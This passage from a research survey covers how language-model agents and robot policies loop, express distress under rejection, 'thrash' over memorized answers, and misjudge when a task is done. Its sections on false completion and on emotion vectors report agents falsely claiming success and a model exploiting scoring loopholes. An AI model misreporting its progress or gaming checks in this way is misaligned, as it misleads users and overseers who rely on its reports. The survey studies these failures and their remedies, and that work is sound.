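where $x$ is the history, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training reacts to a difference. The loss falls when the new model, $\pi$, favors the recovery over the repeat more than the original did.

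Training on 8,000 pairs of actions reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. Its success rate barely changed, but the success rates of larger models rose, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. Identifying loops was essential. In a separate test, training on random pairs of actions from the same runs left the loop rate slightly higher than before.

The training mostly teaches the model what to avoid. At points where the original model had looped, the trained 8B model chose the recorded recovery about as often as before (19.2% versus 20.8%). The largest change was that it declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

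Stopping sooner is an easy way to avoid loops, and an agent that can't recognize repeats has to take fewer actions to reduce them. Suppose every action after a summary has at least a 20% chance of being a repeat, and the agent can't tell which ones are. To average no more than 0.1 repeats per task, it can take an average of at most $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ such actions per task.

Early stopping explains only part of the drop in looping, because the loop rate also fell from 33.2% to 13.1% among runs of 6 to 10 steps. Answering early did not reduce accuracy. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents solved 30.1% of runs, but the trained agent averaged 2.7 steps, compared with 13.0 for the original.

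The trained agent also repeated a call less often when its result had changed before, even when another check would have been reasonable (36.1% of samples, down from 51.7%). A version trained on several kinds of task looped less in two environments where the model already performed very poorly, but it solved slightly fewer tasks there.

### Training while the agent is stuck

Since fixed weights are part of the problem, updating them during the task might help. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *No Time Like the Present*. Every five steps, they trained a small add-on to the network to predict text from the current task, such as the agent's latest reasoning and action. They reset the add-on after each task.

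Training an agent on the text of its own recent actions can make a loop worse. If the agent has just tried the same locked door for the fifth time, training on that text makes a sixth attempt more likely, and the sixth attempt becomes the next training text. In failed runs, the training text became repetitive early and stayed that way.

Their remedy gives less weight to phrases that have already appeared in earlier training text. For each token, the software finds the three-token phrases that contain it and counts how often the most common one has appeared before. If that count is $f$, the token's weight is

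$$w = \max\!\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f}\right)$$

A phrase has full weight when it is new and a weight of 0.2 after it has appeared four times. If the agent's next message combines a familiar phrase with the name of a newly discovered object, the model can still learn from the name.

On text-based household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time without this training, 53.1% with unweighted training and 55.7% with weighted training. Unweighted training didn't lower its average success, but in failed runs it moved the model much further from its original behavior than weighted training did. Gemma-3-12B succeeded 22.4% of the time without training, 22.1% with unweighted training on the agent's own text and 24.3% with the weighted version. Each figure averages three sets of runs, with standard errors of up to about two points.

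Weighted training helped a capable model more on tasks where it tended to repeat itself. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a set of real software bugs from 57.8% to 62.7%. The same model gained little on the household tasks, where its training text was only about a sixth as repetitive.

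## How do language models react to constant rejection, or to training on a wrong answer?

Language models sometimes produce text that reads like human distress when a user rejects every answer, or when training has rewarded a wrong answer to a question they can solve. In both situations, doing the task well doesn't earn a good verdict, whereas an agent stuck in a loop could usually make progress with a better action.

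### Puzzles that no answer can satisfy

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested constant rejection on nine models in *Gemma Needs Help*. In one puzzle, the model must get from 1/6 to 2/3 by adding 1/4, adding 1/6 and multiplying by 2, each once and in any order. The six possible orders give only 3/4, 11/12, 1 and 7/6, so the puzzle has no solution. The user still answers each attempt with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Another puzzle includes a false assurance that at least one valid solution exists.

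Most of the puzzle conversations had three turns, and the longest had eight, with seven rejections. The team also tried insulting or sarcastic replies, simple questions such as what the capital of France is, and five-turn conversations that began with real prompts from a public collection of chat logs. Any solution proposed for an impossible puzzle was in fact wrong, but "Paris" was correct even though it was rejected.

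The team collected 4,000 responses from each model. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each response and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme). To count as frustrated, a response had to contain openly emotional language; making many attempts wasn't enough. A second judge rescored 260 responses and came within one point of the first for 78% of them.

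Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. With the chat-log prompts, no model reached 5 before the third turn.

| Model | Highest score, eight-turn puzzles | Highest score, chat-log prompts |
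|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4 | 5 |

These maximum scores make the families look more alike than they were, and some may be judging errors. The published excerpt for Qwen's score of 7 is a calm restatement of the rules, and the one for Claude's score of 6 is plain arithmetic with "FORBIDDEN" in capitals. Gemini's responses were harshly self-critical but stayed coherent. Gemma's responses at the top of the scale broke down into sentence fragments and rows of crying emojis.

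All three researchers had ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the first judge was a Claude model. These are reasons for some caution about Claude's low scores, though GPT-5.2 and OLMo also scored low, and the second judge came from OpenAI. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

In an earlier test, the team included some hard but solvable puzzles, replied only "Incorrect." to every answer, and used a Gemini model as the judge. By the fifth turn, 34.2% of Gemma 3 27B's responses scored 5 or more, as did 20.3% of those from Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model. These figures aren't comparable with those from the main test, because the puzzles, replies and judge all differed, but they do show that Google's models weren't the only ones affected.

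### What drives the escalation

To test whether the rejections mattered, Soligo and colleagues replaced them with neutral messages such as "Continue" or "Okay". Gemma's average score on the impossible puzzles then stayed at about 1.7 throughout. They conclude that the main cause is negative feedback rather than being stuck on a task. However, with "Okay", Gemma also doesn't learn that its last answer was wrong, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of learning about the failure.

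Gemma reacted much more strongly when it could read its own earlier responses. By the fifth turn, about 80% of its answers scored 5 or more, compared with about 14% when the team kept the rejections but hid those responses. This resembles the way agents copy actions from a long history.

The tendency seems to come from the later stages of Gemma's training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and further training turns it into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned model. The team cut off frustrated Gemma responses partway through, reworded the last part, and had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue them. The three base models behaved much alike. When the team cut responses after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, 2% of base Gemma's continuations and 6% of instruction-tuned Gemma's scored 5 or more. The rate was 0% for instruction-tuned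 Qwen and OLMo.

These percentages come from only ten starting texts, all from conversations with Gemma, so they may not hold for other conversations. The team also had no access to the intermediate stages of Gemma's training, so it couldn't identify which stage increased the frustration.

### Training Gemma to stay calm

Reassuring instructions lowered the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more.

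The team then used direct preference optimization, the kind of training on pairs that *DeLoop* uses against loops. Each of the 280 pairs contained a calm response to a puzzle and a frustrated one. The share of high frustration scores across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, even though the pairs covered only number puzzles. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

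Training the model simply to imitate 650 calm responses did not reduce its frustration. It made the answers longer, which may have left more room for emotional language. With one set of examples, average length on some puzzles rose from 447 to 1,074 words, and frustration increased slightly.

The successful training helped little once a conversation had gone badly. When the team had the retrained model continue a very frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same share as for the base model.

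The training also taught Gemma a calmer tone without necessarily improving its answers. In one training pair, the preferred response works through a solution that uses a number the puzzle doesn't contain, and promises to keep trying. The benchmarks don't show whether the retrained model is more likely to recognize an impossible puzzle and stop.

### Computing 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on testing that model, describes a different conflict. During training, the model had to find the area $S$ of a triangle and correctly reached

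$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12, \qquad S = 24$$

The model then wrote 48, pointed out the mistake and wrote 48 again. After many more attempts, some in capital letters and one in which it blamed a demon, it derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this pattern "answer thrashing".

The training data listed 48 as the correct answer, so the model had received a higher reward for writing it. The conflict probably develops like this:

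1. Training on the mislabeled problem makes "48" more likely whenever that problem appears.
2. Training on many correctly labeled problems teaches the model to do algebra and to report the result.
3. When the model comes to write its answer, its working favors 24 but the memorized link favors 48.
4. If it writes 48, the text now contradicts itself. The model writes a correction, which brings it back to step 3.

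The model's corrections can't remove the link, because its weights stay fixed while it writes. If each attempt had an 80% chance of producing 48, the model would need five attempts on average to write 24 once. Training could even reinforce the outbursts if the reward depends only on the final answer, because a response that ends in 48 would be rewarded as a whole, including the thrashing. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether this happens.

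Evidence from inside the network supports the idea that the model had memorized the answer. Anthropic traced the output "48" back to features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. One of these, a "say 48" feature, was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes internal activity in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" for the same part of the text. Both analyses cover only this one transcript.

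A fixed wrong label, unlike the random verdict errors discussed earlier, trains the model toward the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, so the model can memorize that answer even if its general ability keeps improving.

### How common is answer thrashing?

Answer thrashing is very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports it in around 0.01% of training transcripts. This is about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for that model. The model usually recovered and gave the right answer, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic did not see answer thrashing in pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common when either model is deployed.

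Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, so wrong labels are not the only cause. Anthropic now suspects that memorized sequences more generally can cause thrashing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in up to 4% of the model's training transcripts, it committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times, compared with a peak above 10% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Strong expressions of distress peaked at 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.4% for another model, Mythos 5. These rates aren't comparable with the 0.01%, because they include cases without a memorized answer. In one such case, Opus 5 switched 30 times between two defensible answers to an ambiguous probability problem.

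### A wrong verdict now or in the past

Rejection and answer thrashing need different repairs. Starting a new conversation clears the history of rejection, but correcting the label for the triangle problem doesn't remove the preference for 48 that the model learned in training. Similarly, repairing the cup robot's camera doesn't undo what the robot learned from false verdicts.

A model whose answers are rejected can also question the faulty verdict, because the verdict is in its context. One prompt in the chat logs was about a "De Monsa rule", which may not exist. After several rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that repeating "incorrect" wouldn't change its answer, and suggested that the user might be testing whether it would make something up. Gemma 3 12B apologized and said the rule was part of US copyright law. During answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 wrote that its fingers were possessed.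 The wrong reward does not appear in the text in that case, so the model has only its own contradictory output to explain.

Training still matters in both cases. Gemma and OLMo responded very differently to the same rejections, so Gemma's reaction depends on what it learned in training as well as on the user.

### Distress, or a style of writing?

Some researchers take the distress-like language seriously as a possible sign of suffering. Anthropic is uncertain whether welfare applies to its models, but considers it possible enough to investigate. In an interview before its release, Opus 4.6 described answer thrashing as a plausible candidate for bad experience, because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has worked out. The structural argument is that a system that computes one thing and is compelled to do another has a conflict of the kind that goes with suffering in people.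 The model's endorsement is weak evidence for this, because training shaped what it writes about itself. In similar interviews, Opus 5 described its own reports as unreliable in 96.9% of responses.

Alternatively, the models may have learned how people write when they keep failing, and produce that style without feeling anything. The base models fit this explanation, since they continued frustrated text in a similar way without any training as assistants. The mismatch behind answer thrashing also doesn't always come with emotional language. During Opus 5's training, the model repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its private reasoning, then gave 0.82 without comment. Soligo and colleagues say their behavioral evidence can't distinguish internal states from role-play or learned patterns.

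Gemma's emotional language did not come only from the last few layers, where the model selects its words. Preference training restricted to layers from 40 onward had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. The team also measured how strongly the middle layers favored words for six basic emotions. In one frustrated conversation, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the retrained model processed the same text, neither anger nor sadness rose above 0.2. The training therefore changed more than the final choice of words, though this measurement still defines an emotion by its vocabulary.

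Anthropic averaged the activity of emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity associated with particular emotion words, across 40 cases of answer thrashing in Mythos Preview. The "stubborn" and "outraged" vectors jumped at the first wrong output, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. The "calm" and "content" vectors showed the opposite pattern.

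A similar pattern appeared without any rejection. In one task, the tool that Mythos Preview used to run commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while the "desperate" vector rose gradually, and the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. In some other tasks, these vectors rose before the model exploited a loophole in the scoring, which makes them relevant to safety whether or not the model feels anything.

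None of these measurements can show that a model feels anything, and the feature and vector names can mislead. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. The feature's activity might reflect hidden distress, or something that difficult problems have in common. When Anthropic let models choose between tasks, the "enraged" vector was more active on the tasks that Opus 4.6 preferred (correlation 0.44). Anthropic interprets this as heightened engagement rather than anger.

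The readings also depend on who seems to be asking. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on two later Claude models, Mythos 5's emotion readings looked happier when the question came with an introduction from Anthropic's welfare team.

Training a model to sound calm could make the question harder to answer. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a critique of Anthropic's approach, warns against optimizing for what a model says about its welfare. Soligo and colleagues found no sign that Gemma's negative states had become hidden, but they worry that a more capable model could learn to stop expressing such states while still having them. Signs of negative emotion are also useful to engineers. Anthropic has used them to find and fix badly framed training tasks, and when a model argues with itself over 24 and 48, the label may be wrong.

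## Can an agent judge for itself when it is done?

Without an outside signal, an agent has to judge from its own observations whether its task is complete. It can stop too early or carry on after it has succeeded. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) call these errors "premature termination" and "termination miss" in *Diagnosing with Insights*. They list loops separately, since an agent can repeat itself before it has finished the task.

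An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish these errors from a failure to do the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates them using a simulated household robot that receives one camera image per step and no information about whether its actions worked. The robot must end each attempt with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on", which a program compares with the true state of the house. Each model made 1,000 attempts.

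| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL frequently failed to stop. In 201 of the 399 attempts where it reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting anything, mostly by moving around the house.

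Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the opposite problem. It falsely reported success in 69.9% of all attempts. The small gap between its two scores therefore doesn't indicate good judgment, because a model that nearly always reports success will usually report it when it does succeed. Across the ten models the team analyzed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the attempt, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

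Better information about individual actions helped only some models. When the robot was told that an object was out of reach or that its path was blocked, Gemini's rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13.0 points. InternVL's rate rose by only 1.5 points, although it ran into far fewer obstacles.

### Carrying on without the object

A VLA typically has no output that means "finished", so an observer has to infer this from its movements. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, treat a policy as declaring completion when its actions stop changing significantly. If $d_t$ is 1 when that happens and $G(I_t)$ is 1 when the camera images show that the goal is met, then false completion means

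$$d_t = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad G(I_t) = 0$$

The team also uses the term more loosely for a policy that moves on to the next part of a task after the current part has visibly failed. For example, a robot drops a bottle on the way to a basket, still moves its empty gripper to the basket, opens the gripper and stops.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy relying more on the robot's joint and gripper positions than on the camera. A policy can easily learn to do this from demonstrations, where a closed gripper moving away from the table almost always holds the object.

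To test the explanation, the researchers made a real robot close its gripper too early, next to a cup. The gripper position then suggested a successful grasp, while the camera showed the cup still on the table. The robot went on to the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. When they replaced the position readings with zeros, it did so in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the others. But success on the normal task fell from 70% to 40%, so removing the readings isn't a good fix. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar zeros rather than the missing information.

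ReViP keeps the position readings and strengthens the visual information. A separate vision-language model looks at the scene once for each short batch of movements and works out the current stage, for instance that the robot is not holding the cream cheese. The software converts this into numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift the policy's internal representation $P$ of the images and instruction:

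$$\tilde P = P + \alpha(\gamma \odot P + \beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned strength, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own factor. The policy then uses $\tilde P$ and the position readings to choose its movements.

The team built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks in which replaying a memorized movement fails. The object drops during the task in five of them, the target swaps places with a similar object in two, and both the target and its destination move in one. The original policy, π0, succeeded in 36% of attempts and ReViP in 59%, or 62% with a larger observer model. On a real robot, average success rose from 62% to 88% over five conditions with ten trials each. Successes rose from four to eight with a dropped cup and from three to seven with a dropped toy.

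These figures measure task success, not how often the robot wrongly stopped, and some of the gain probably came from choosing the right object. The repair also relies on an outside observer, much like the success detectors that some robots use to end a step. It therefore doesn't show that the original policy can learn to judge completion on its own.

### No examples of standing still

A policy may also fail to stop because its training never included stopping. Jang, Choi and colleagues point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some teams also delete the moments when the robot is still. The policy therefore learns a movement for every input and has no example in which it should hold its position.

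Their October 2026 study tested this at the start of a task. Six trained policies received an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. All six started moving in every one of 200 attempts, and five of them completed a task nobody had requested, at rates from 30.5% to 94.0%. Two versions of the GR00T policy also received impossible instructions such as "paint the cabinet red". Both always moved, and they completed one of the kitchen tasks in 61% and 73% of attempts.

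The instruction still determined which task the two GR00T policies did, though not whether they acted. When it named a different task from the one the starting scene was made for, they completed the named task in 92% and 96% of attempts.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept a robot still. In three policies it increased the number of unrequested tasks, and it cut another policy's success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.
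- A gate compared the policy's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked in at least 96% of attempts for five policies. For the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of attempts with the instruction "xxx".
- Extra training included examples with no real task, where the correct response was to hold still. The three resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 attempts without a real instruction, but in two of them the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three still moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of attempts.

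These experiments concern starting, but missing examples should also matter after success, as with the cup robot whose training episodes always ended at the goal. The results suggest that adding examples of holding still could help, although the robot might learn what the examples look like without learning the general rule.

### Remembering which stage comes next

Even a policy that uses its camera well can't always tell how much of a task it has completed. *ActMem-VLA* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot picks up a mango, weighs it on a scale and puts it in a basket. The robot holds the mango just above the scale twice, once before weighing it and once after. The camera images and joint positions are almost the same both times, but the robot should lower the mango the first time and move it to the basket the second time. A policy without memory may weigh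 the mango again or skip the weighing.

Their September 2026 system adds a memory of the robot's past actions. A small network compresses those actions into a summary, which it updates after each batch of movements. The underlying policy, π0.5, generates movements by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps. Another added network uses the summary to carry out the first four steps, which set the general direction, and the original policy does the other six. Only the added parts need training.

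| Real-robot task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh a mango, then put it in a basket | 10% | 65% |
| Lift and return a bowl twice, then press a button | 85% | 100% |
| Press a button three times, then move aside | 15% | 35% |
| Lift and return a bowl three times, then press a button | 30% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the mango result is clear (2 successes against 13), but the smaller differences are uncertain. The last three tasks directly test whether the robot can stop repeating an action, and three repetitions remained difficult even with memory.

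A limit of 600 steps per attempt had hidden this weakness in a simulated benchmark. The policy without memory succeeded almost every time on several counting tasks because it could repeat the same actions until it happened to meet the success condition. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a shorter limit for each task, based on the length of the human demonstrations. Average success was then 80.8% with memory and 65.2% without it.

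The benefit of the memory depends on the task. Removing it reduced success from 80.0% to 38.3% in a simulated task with seven repetitions, but raised success slightly, from 45.0% to 50.0%, in another that involved moving three bowls.

A record of actions also doesn't show whether they worked. If the mango slipped out of the gripper on the way to the scale, the record would still look like that of a normal weighing. The robot could then make the error Li and colleagues describe, so it needs to check the camera as well as its record.

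### What ends a language-model agent's run?

The software that runs a language-model agent needs a rule for ending the run. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined this rule in 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on the model's output. In three, the surrounding program decides. The documentation for the remaining framework was incomplete.

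| What ends the run | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the model's reply | CAMEL |
| A reply that doesn't call a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| A call to a special "final answer" tool | smolagents |
| An event or condition in the surrounding program | LlamaIndex Workflows |

The team chose the frameworks by hand, so the count doesn't show how common each rule is in general. A turn limit can also end a run, whether or not the task is complete.

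Ending a run when the model replies without a tool call is convenient, but the model may also reply this way to ask a question or describe its next step. OpenHands has a separate status for stuck agents, but it marks a run "finished" when a reply contains no tool call, even if the model stopped partway through the task.

Wang and colleagues compared two stopping rules in a small test with eight models. Agents that had to write a stage marker completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose turn ended when they made no tool call. The marker was missing at the end of 22.7% of the runs that required one, while only 1.6% ended with a false claim of completion. The two set-ups also used different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

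### How accurate are an agent's progress reports?

The same study tested whether models can identify which stage of a task they have reached. In a simulation of customer support at a telephone company, the agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: needing information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program worked out the correct label from the state of the customer's account and phone. It accepted either of the first two labels before the agent had changed anything.

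Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four left out the label in about 90% or more of their messages. The table shows how often five of the others gave the right label.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
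| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their messages in an extra layer of formatting, which the scoring program removed for these figures.)

The older models were poor at reporting work in progress. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage before any action, and the rest were for completion. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in the middle of a task but often failed to report that it had finished.

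Some of this reluctance looks reasonable. In 20 of the tasks, the agent should end by transferring the customer to a human. GPT-6 Astra never labeled those tasks as completed, perhaps because the customer's problem wasn't solved yet. In the other tasks, it never reported completion before the customer indicated the problem was fixed (0 of 42 messages). A support worker might also wait for that confirmation. But software that relied on the label would keep the agent running after the work was done.

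A model's report can also change when its progress doesn't. In scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have been reporting that their own part was finished, when the software required a report on the whole task. Because the team made both changes at once, the increase doesn't show the effect of removing the tool alone.

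### The agent that kept adding sheets

In ordinary desktop work, an agent that fails to stop can leave a mess. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent that operates Windows applications, giving it 1,258 commands over three weeks. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the team later repeated the commands with four other models from the same period. The agent had to output "done" to end each task.

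GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. Across all five models, 2,148 attempts completed part of a task, and 410 of those (19.1%) involved a termination failure. This category includes stopping early, continuing without effect and repeating an action, so the total doesn't show how common each error was.

In one case, the agent correctly created a new sheet in Excel but didn't output "done". It then kept activating the same control, adding more sheets. Loop detection could miss this because each click changes the workbook. To know that one sheet was enough, the agent has to compare the workbook with the original command.

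Agents also stopped just before finishing a task. When a user asked an agent to save a Word document as a PDF, it opened the export menu and chose the format but never clicked the final Save button. Kodandaram and colleagues count this as a separate kind of failure, in which the agent doesn't recognize the action that puts a change into effect.

### Confident claims of success

An agent that stops early often reports that it succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which ended in failure. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. About 6% of all conversations ended in a false claim of success.

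The rate was only 3% of failures in telephone support, where the simulated customer can inspect the phone and contradict the agent. This suggests that independent checking helps, but the tasks differed in other ways, and only one of the three settings had such a customer.

Asking another language model to review the conversation worked poorly. Advani tried five judge models with several kinds of instructions, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5) at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing statements such as "your refund has been processed", which appear in both real and false successes. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it needs training examples with known outcomes and may not transfer to other kinds of work.

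### Asking for evidence before stopping

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, August 2026) describes evidence-carrying termination, which replaces the judge's opinion with a fixed check of the agent's records. The agent can propose to stop, but a separate program decides whether it may.

Suppose an agent has to report a shop's total sales for March, and the shop has two branches. The method works as follows:

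1. Before the run, someone writes a contract that specifies the required answer, the shop and month it must cover, and the calculations the agent may use.
2. During the run, the software logs a receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains the value returned, where it came from, what it covers and whether the call succeeded.
3. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate. This might give the total as 200 and cite two receipts, for 120 and 80, with addition as the calculation.
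4. The program confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this log, and that no required answer is missing.
5. It looks up each cited receipt and checks that the call succeeded and that the value is for the right shop and month.
6. It repeats the calculation. If the result matches the certificate, the agent may stop. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue.

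A total of 210 would fail at step 6, and a receipt for February would fail at step 5.

Liu first tested the method on 36 made-up tasks, each with one sound record and eight faulty ones. The comparison included an existing program for approving completion, which has some permissive shortcuts, and a language model that read the full record.

| Method | Faulty records accepted (of 288) | Sound records not accepted (of 36) |
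|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 252 | 0 |
| Language model | 56 | 18 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 0 |

In a second test, agents could keep working after a refusal. Each method handled 66 runs that began with all the necessary evidence and 66 that began with some of it missing.

| Method | Stopped too early (of 66) | Completed with evidence (of 132) | Continued needlessly (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
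| Existing program | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 97 | 0 |

Both the evidence check and the existing program accepted every run that began with complete evidence, so the check didn't cause more missed completions. Of the 66 runs that began without complete evidence, the check led to 31 supported answers and left 35 runs without one. The existing program led to 26 supported answers and 40 premature stops. The check mostly turned unsupported answers into visibly unfinished tasks, which are still failures, but the user knows about them.

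The method used an average of 0.90 more turns, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the existing program. The extra cost was about a quarter of a cent.

### Can the checker fail too?

The checker is a success signal, so it can produce false positives and false negatives. Liu acknowledges that the checker can confirm only that the log supports the answer, not that the answer is true. If the contract leaves out a requirement, the agent can stop without meeting it. For example, if the contract omits a shop's third branch, the program will accept a total for two. False data in the log can also pass every check. The program uses digital fingerprints to detect changes to a receipt, but they don't show whether the original reading was correct.

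The perfect score in the first test is also limited evidence, because Liu designed the faults to match the checks. When he removed the check for missing answers, the program accepted all 36 records with that fault, and the same happened with altered values when he removed the repeated calculation. The second test included three new kinds of fault. The evidence check made no premature stops in 18 runs with these faults, compared with 6 for the existing program. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample of runs with one model on artificial tasks.

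The method still has advantages over a language-model judge. Confident wording doesn't affect it, it always gives the same record the same verdict, and it gives a reason for each refusal that an engineer can inspect. If the program crashes, the agent is not allowed to stop. This avoids a false success but leaves the signal stuck at "not done", so the run still needs a time or turn limit.

This method is harder to apply to physical tasks. A sales figure can come straight from a database, but the evidence that a cup is on a shelf would probably come from a camera and a success classifier. If the camera froze just after an earlier success, the log would contain a valid-looking receipt for the wrong moment. Checking the camera's time stamps could catch this fault, but not a classifier that mistakes an empty shelf for one with a cup on it.
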